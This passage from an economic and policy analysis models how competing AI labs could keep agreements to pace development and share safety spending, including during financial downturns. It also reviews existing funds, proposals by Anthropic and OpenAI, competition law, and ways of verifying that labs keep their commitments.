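| 15% | 40% | 9.09 | 8.23 |
| 20% | 40% | 6.25 | 6.27 |

The agreement holds if capital becomes more expensive or safety research slows, but not if both happen, although the difference in the last row is tiny. With the threshold at its original speed, the agreement would fail once the discount rate passed about 21 percent.

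Both firms in the model have the same discount rate. If capital became more expensive for lab A alone, A would be the first to leave the agreement, since a firm can always secure at least the racing payoff by racing. An agreement therefore lasts only as long as its most impatient member prefers it to racing.

However, development costs nothing in the model, while a real lab needs money to race. A lab that can't afford a large training run may keep to a slow pace it would otherwise abandon. The lab most likely to break an agreement is probably one that already has its chips under contract but doubts it will still exist in three years.

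### When one lab cannot pay its part

Fudenberg and Koh take safety progress as given, so their firms promise to limit speed and never have to pay for safety. We can examine promises about spending by returning to the three labs that share safety work. Each lab's payoff is its own speed spending multiplied by total safety spending. Suppose that before the downturn they agreed to spend 15 each on safety instead of 10, which raised each lab's payoff from 900 to 1,125. Then A's budget falls to 32.

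| After A's fall | A's safety spending | B's and C's, each | Total | A's payoff | B's and C's payoff, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement collapses | 4 | 12 | 28 | 784 | 784 |
| Every lab still pays 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 765 | 1,125 |
| Every lab pays 37.5% of its budget | 12 | 15 | 42 | 840 | 1,050 |
| A pays 4, and B and C keep paying 15 | 4 | 15 | 34 | 952 | 850 |
| A pays 4, and B and C pay the missing 8 | 4 | 19 | 42 | 1,176 | 882 |

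A strict conditional pledge ("I spend 15 if you both do") is dangerous here. Lab A is slightly better off if the agreement collapses than if it spends 15, and once A stops, the pledge releases B and C too. A pledge by each lab to spend a share of its own budget works better, because all three labs then gain from keeping it.

If A really can pay only 4, B and C do better to keep to the agreement themselves than to let it collapse. They do better still if they split A's missing 8 between them. But neither would pay its half alone, since a lab that paid 19 while the other paid 15 would get 798 instead of 850. Covering the 8 would also leave B and C only 21 each for speed against A's 28, so they would probably insist that A not use the relief to overtake them. And A has a reason to exaggerate its troubles, because it gets 952 or more if the others believe it can pay only 4, compared with 840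 if it pays its share.

A downturn also makes cheating more tempting. Before it, A could have gained 100 for one year by cutting safety to 5, but would have lost 225 in every later year once the agreement collapsed. It would have kept its word if it valued next year's payoff at 31 percent or more of this year's. In the downturn, with a budget of 32 and a pledge of 37.5 percent, A gains 121 by cheating and loses only 56 in each later year, so it has to value next year's payoff at 68 percent or more. A lab with an even chance of going bankrupt within the year can't value next year's payoff that highly. If A expected to get its full budget back next year, 35 percent would be enough, so a pledge is more likely to survive a short downturn than a long one.

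Matching instead makes safety cheaper for A. Suppose B and C each spend 10, and each adds another quarter of a unit for every unit A spends. A's best choice rises from 6 to about 9.3, and total spending rises from 26 to 34. But matching helps least when A is poorest. B and C add a combined 2 if A can afford only 4, and no matching funds if A spends nothing.

A joint fund could instead collect a share of each lab's revenue. Suppose A got 24 of its 40 from customers and 16 from investors, who now provide only 8. A fund that takes a tenth of revenue still receives 2.4 from A. This suits a lab that loses investment but keeps its customers. If A loses customers too, it owes less without having to ask for relief. The fund keeps what it has already collected even if A goes bankrupt, and B's and C's payments don't depend on A's.

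A levy for outside research could take a percentage of what labs spend on compute, either by law or as a condition of belonging to an industry body. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, a 1 percent levy would raise about $180 million a year from that company alone. The income would be steady because labs sign compute contracts years ahead. But A would owe as much as before just when it was short of cash. Letting A pay late, with interest, would protect the research better than cancelling the debt.

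Labs may respond to a fund or a levy by cutting their own shared research, so the money is most useful for work they wouldn't otherwise do.

### Existing funds and promises

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The companies and several philanthropists provided more than $10 million. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic used about $49 million of compute a day, so the fund would have paid for about five hours of Anthropic's compute.

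Governments have contributed more. Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years for a similar body. The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. The project began with £15 million in 2025 and grew to about £27 million after OpenAI and others joined. It is the closest that governments and labs have to a joint fund, but each lab chooses how much to contribute.

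Recent promises are mostly about controls and speed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed. A lab could apparently comply and still cut most of its safety research.

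In his September essay, Amodei had asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek a similar understanding with authoritarian states. These steps would follow the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised on its own. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers have far more to study in today's models than they did in those of 2023.

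In his November essay, he moves from agreements towards a law. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that regulators could also block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. If a lab trained a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would keep it from using each one to train others for about three quarters of that time. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would do so for about an eighth.

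Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards improve. This is close to Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, whereas a fixed waiting period slows a lab down whether or not safety has caught up. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose ground to faster ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

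Neither company's proposal appears to specify an amount for safety spending or what a lab may do when it runs short of money.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for it to slow down. Other critics fear that government limits would mainly protect the established companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that paces lets its rival catch up, so pacing does not necessarily protect the leader. But a rule that held every lab to the same speed would keep the leader in front, and a lab that had lost its funding would stay behind.

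### What competition law allows

Paying outside researchers from a common fund carries the least legal risk, because each lab remains free to develop and sell its models as it likes. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research project against any harm to competition. If the companies notify the authorities of the project, the act also limits the damages they could owe.

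An agreement to slow down is much riskier legally. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. Labs would be making a similar argument if they defended a slowdown by saying that racing was too dangerous. The EU's main competition rule explicitly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Labs could still defend such an agreement if it was necessary for a benefit that consumers shared. EU rules automatically permit many joint research projects, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, which the leading labs might exceed.

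Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious of joint safety commitments. In 1969 the US government sued the large American carmakers over a joint research arrangement that it said had delayed pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. A safety pledge is therefore easier to defend if it sets a minimum and leaves every lab free to do more.

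The law would probably let B and C pay more into a research fund when A paid less. Paying A to slow down would be legally riskier, because the Supreme Court held in 2013 that a drug company that pays a rival to delay a competing product may break antitrust law.

Neither US nor EU authorities appear to have exempted AI safety agreements from antitrust law. In December 2024 the US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made it harder for companies to predict what would be acceptable. Companies can still ask the Justice Department about a specific plan. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. One possible route is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement the government has approved. A president's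 signature on an accord doesn't provide that defence by itself.

### Checking that labs keep their word

An agreement also needs a way to detect cheating quickly. In the example with a 6 percent hazard, pacing fails if a firm can hide its progress for more than 8 months, or for more than 4 months when capital is expensive. An annual audit would be too slow in either case.

Outsiders can't yet check even simple claims about speed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see the day it starts. The company also decides which work counts as safety research and so is exempt from its 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators, like bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee, could check both if they get the access they were promised.

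The proposed measures of capability have similar problems. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on shared measures of progress, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. InfoCom reports that Pachocki himself considers the figures hard to compare between labs, and that they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

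Safety spending is easier to misstate than speed, because a lab can relabel other work as safety or report planned work as completed. Written reports may not help much, and thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. Cash payments to a fund are easier to verify, because the trustee knows whether the money has arrived. Donated compute is less reliable, because a lab could value time on idle chips at full price even though donating it cost almost nothing.

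A lab's accounts could also help the others check its claims. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic's claim that it delayed a training run, partly because it appears in the company's share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. If listed labs had to report safety spending under a common definition, inflating the figure would carry the same risk. B and C also need to know whether A really can't pay, but exchanging detailed financial plans could itself break competition law. An independent accountant could examine A's books and tell B and C only how much relief A qualifies for.

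### A cautious public developer

A government could also develop advanced AI itself and put safety first. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in this, because a developer that can credibly commit to caution gives its competitors a reason to slow down. A public developer has no shareholders to satisfy, so its commitment may be easier to believe than a company's. The school also reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

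The same research finds that adding competitors makes the race riskier, which is an argument against starting a new public lab. In a downturn, a government could instead take over a struggling lab. In the public-goods model, suppose a government bought A and had it spend 20 of its 32 on safety, up from 4. B and C would rely on this work and cut their own safety spending from 12 each to about 6.7. Total safety spending would rise from 28 to 33.3, only a third of the 16 that A added.

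The figure leaves out any effect on speed, the main benefit Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have in mind. Public ownership doesn't guarantee caution. Governments also cut budgets in recessions, and ministers who saw AI as a contest with another country might tell the lab to hurry.
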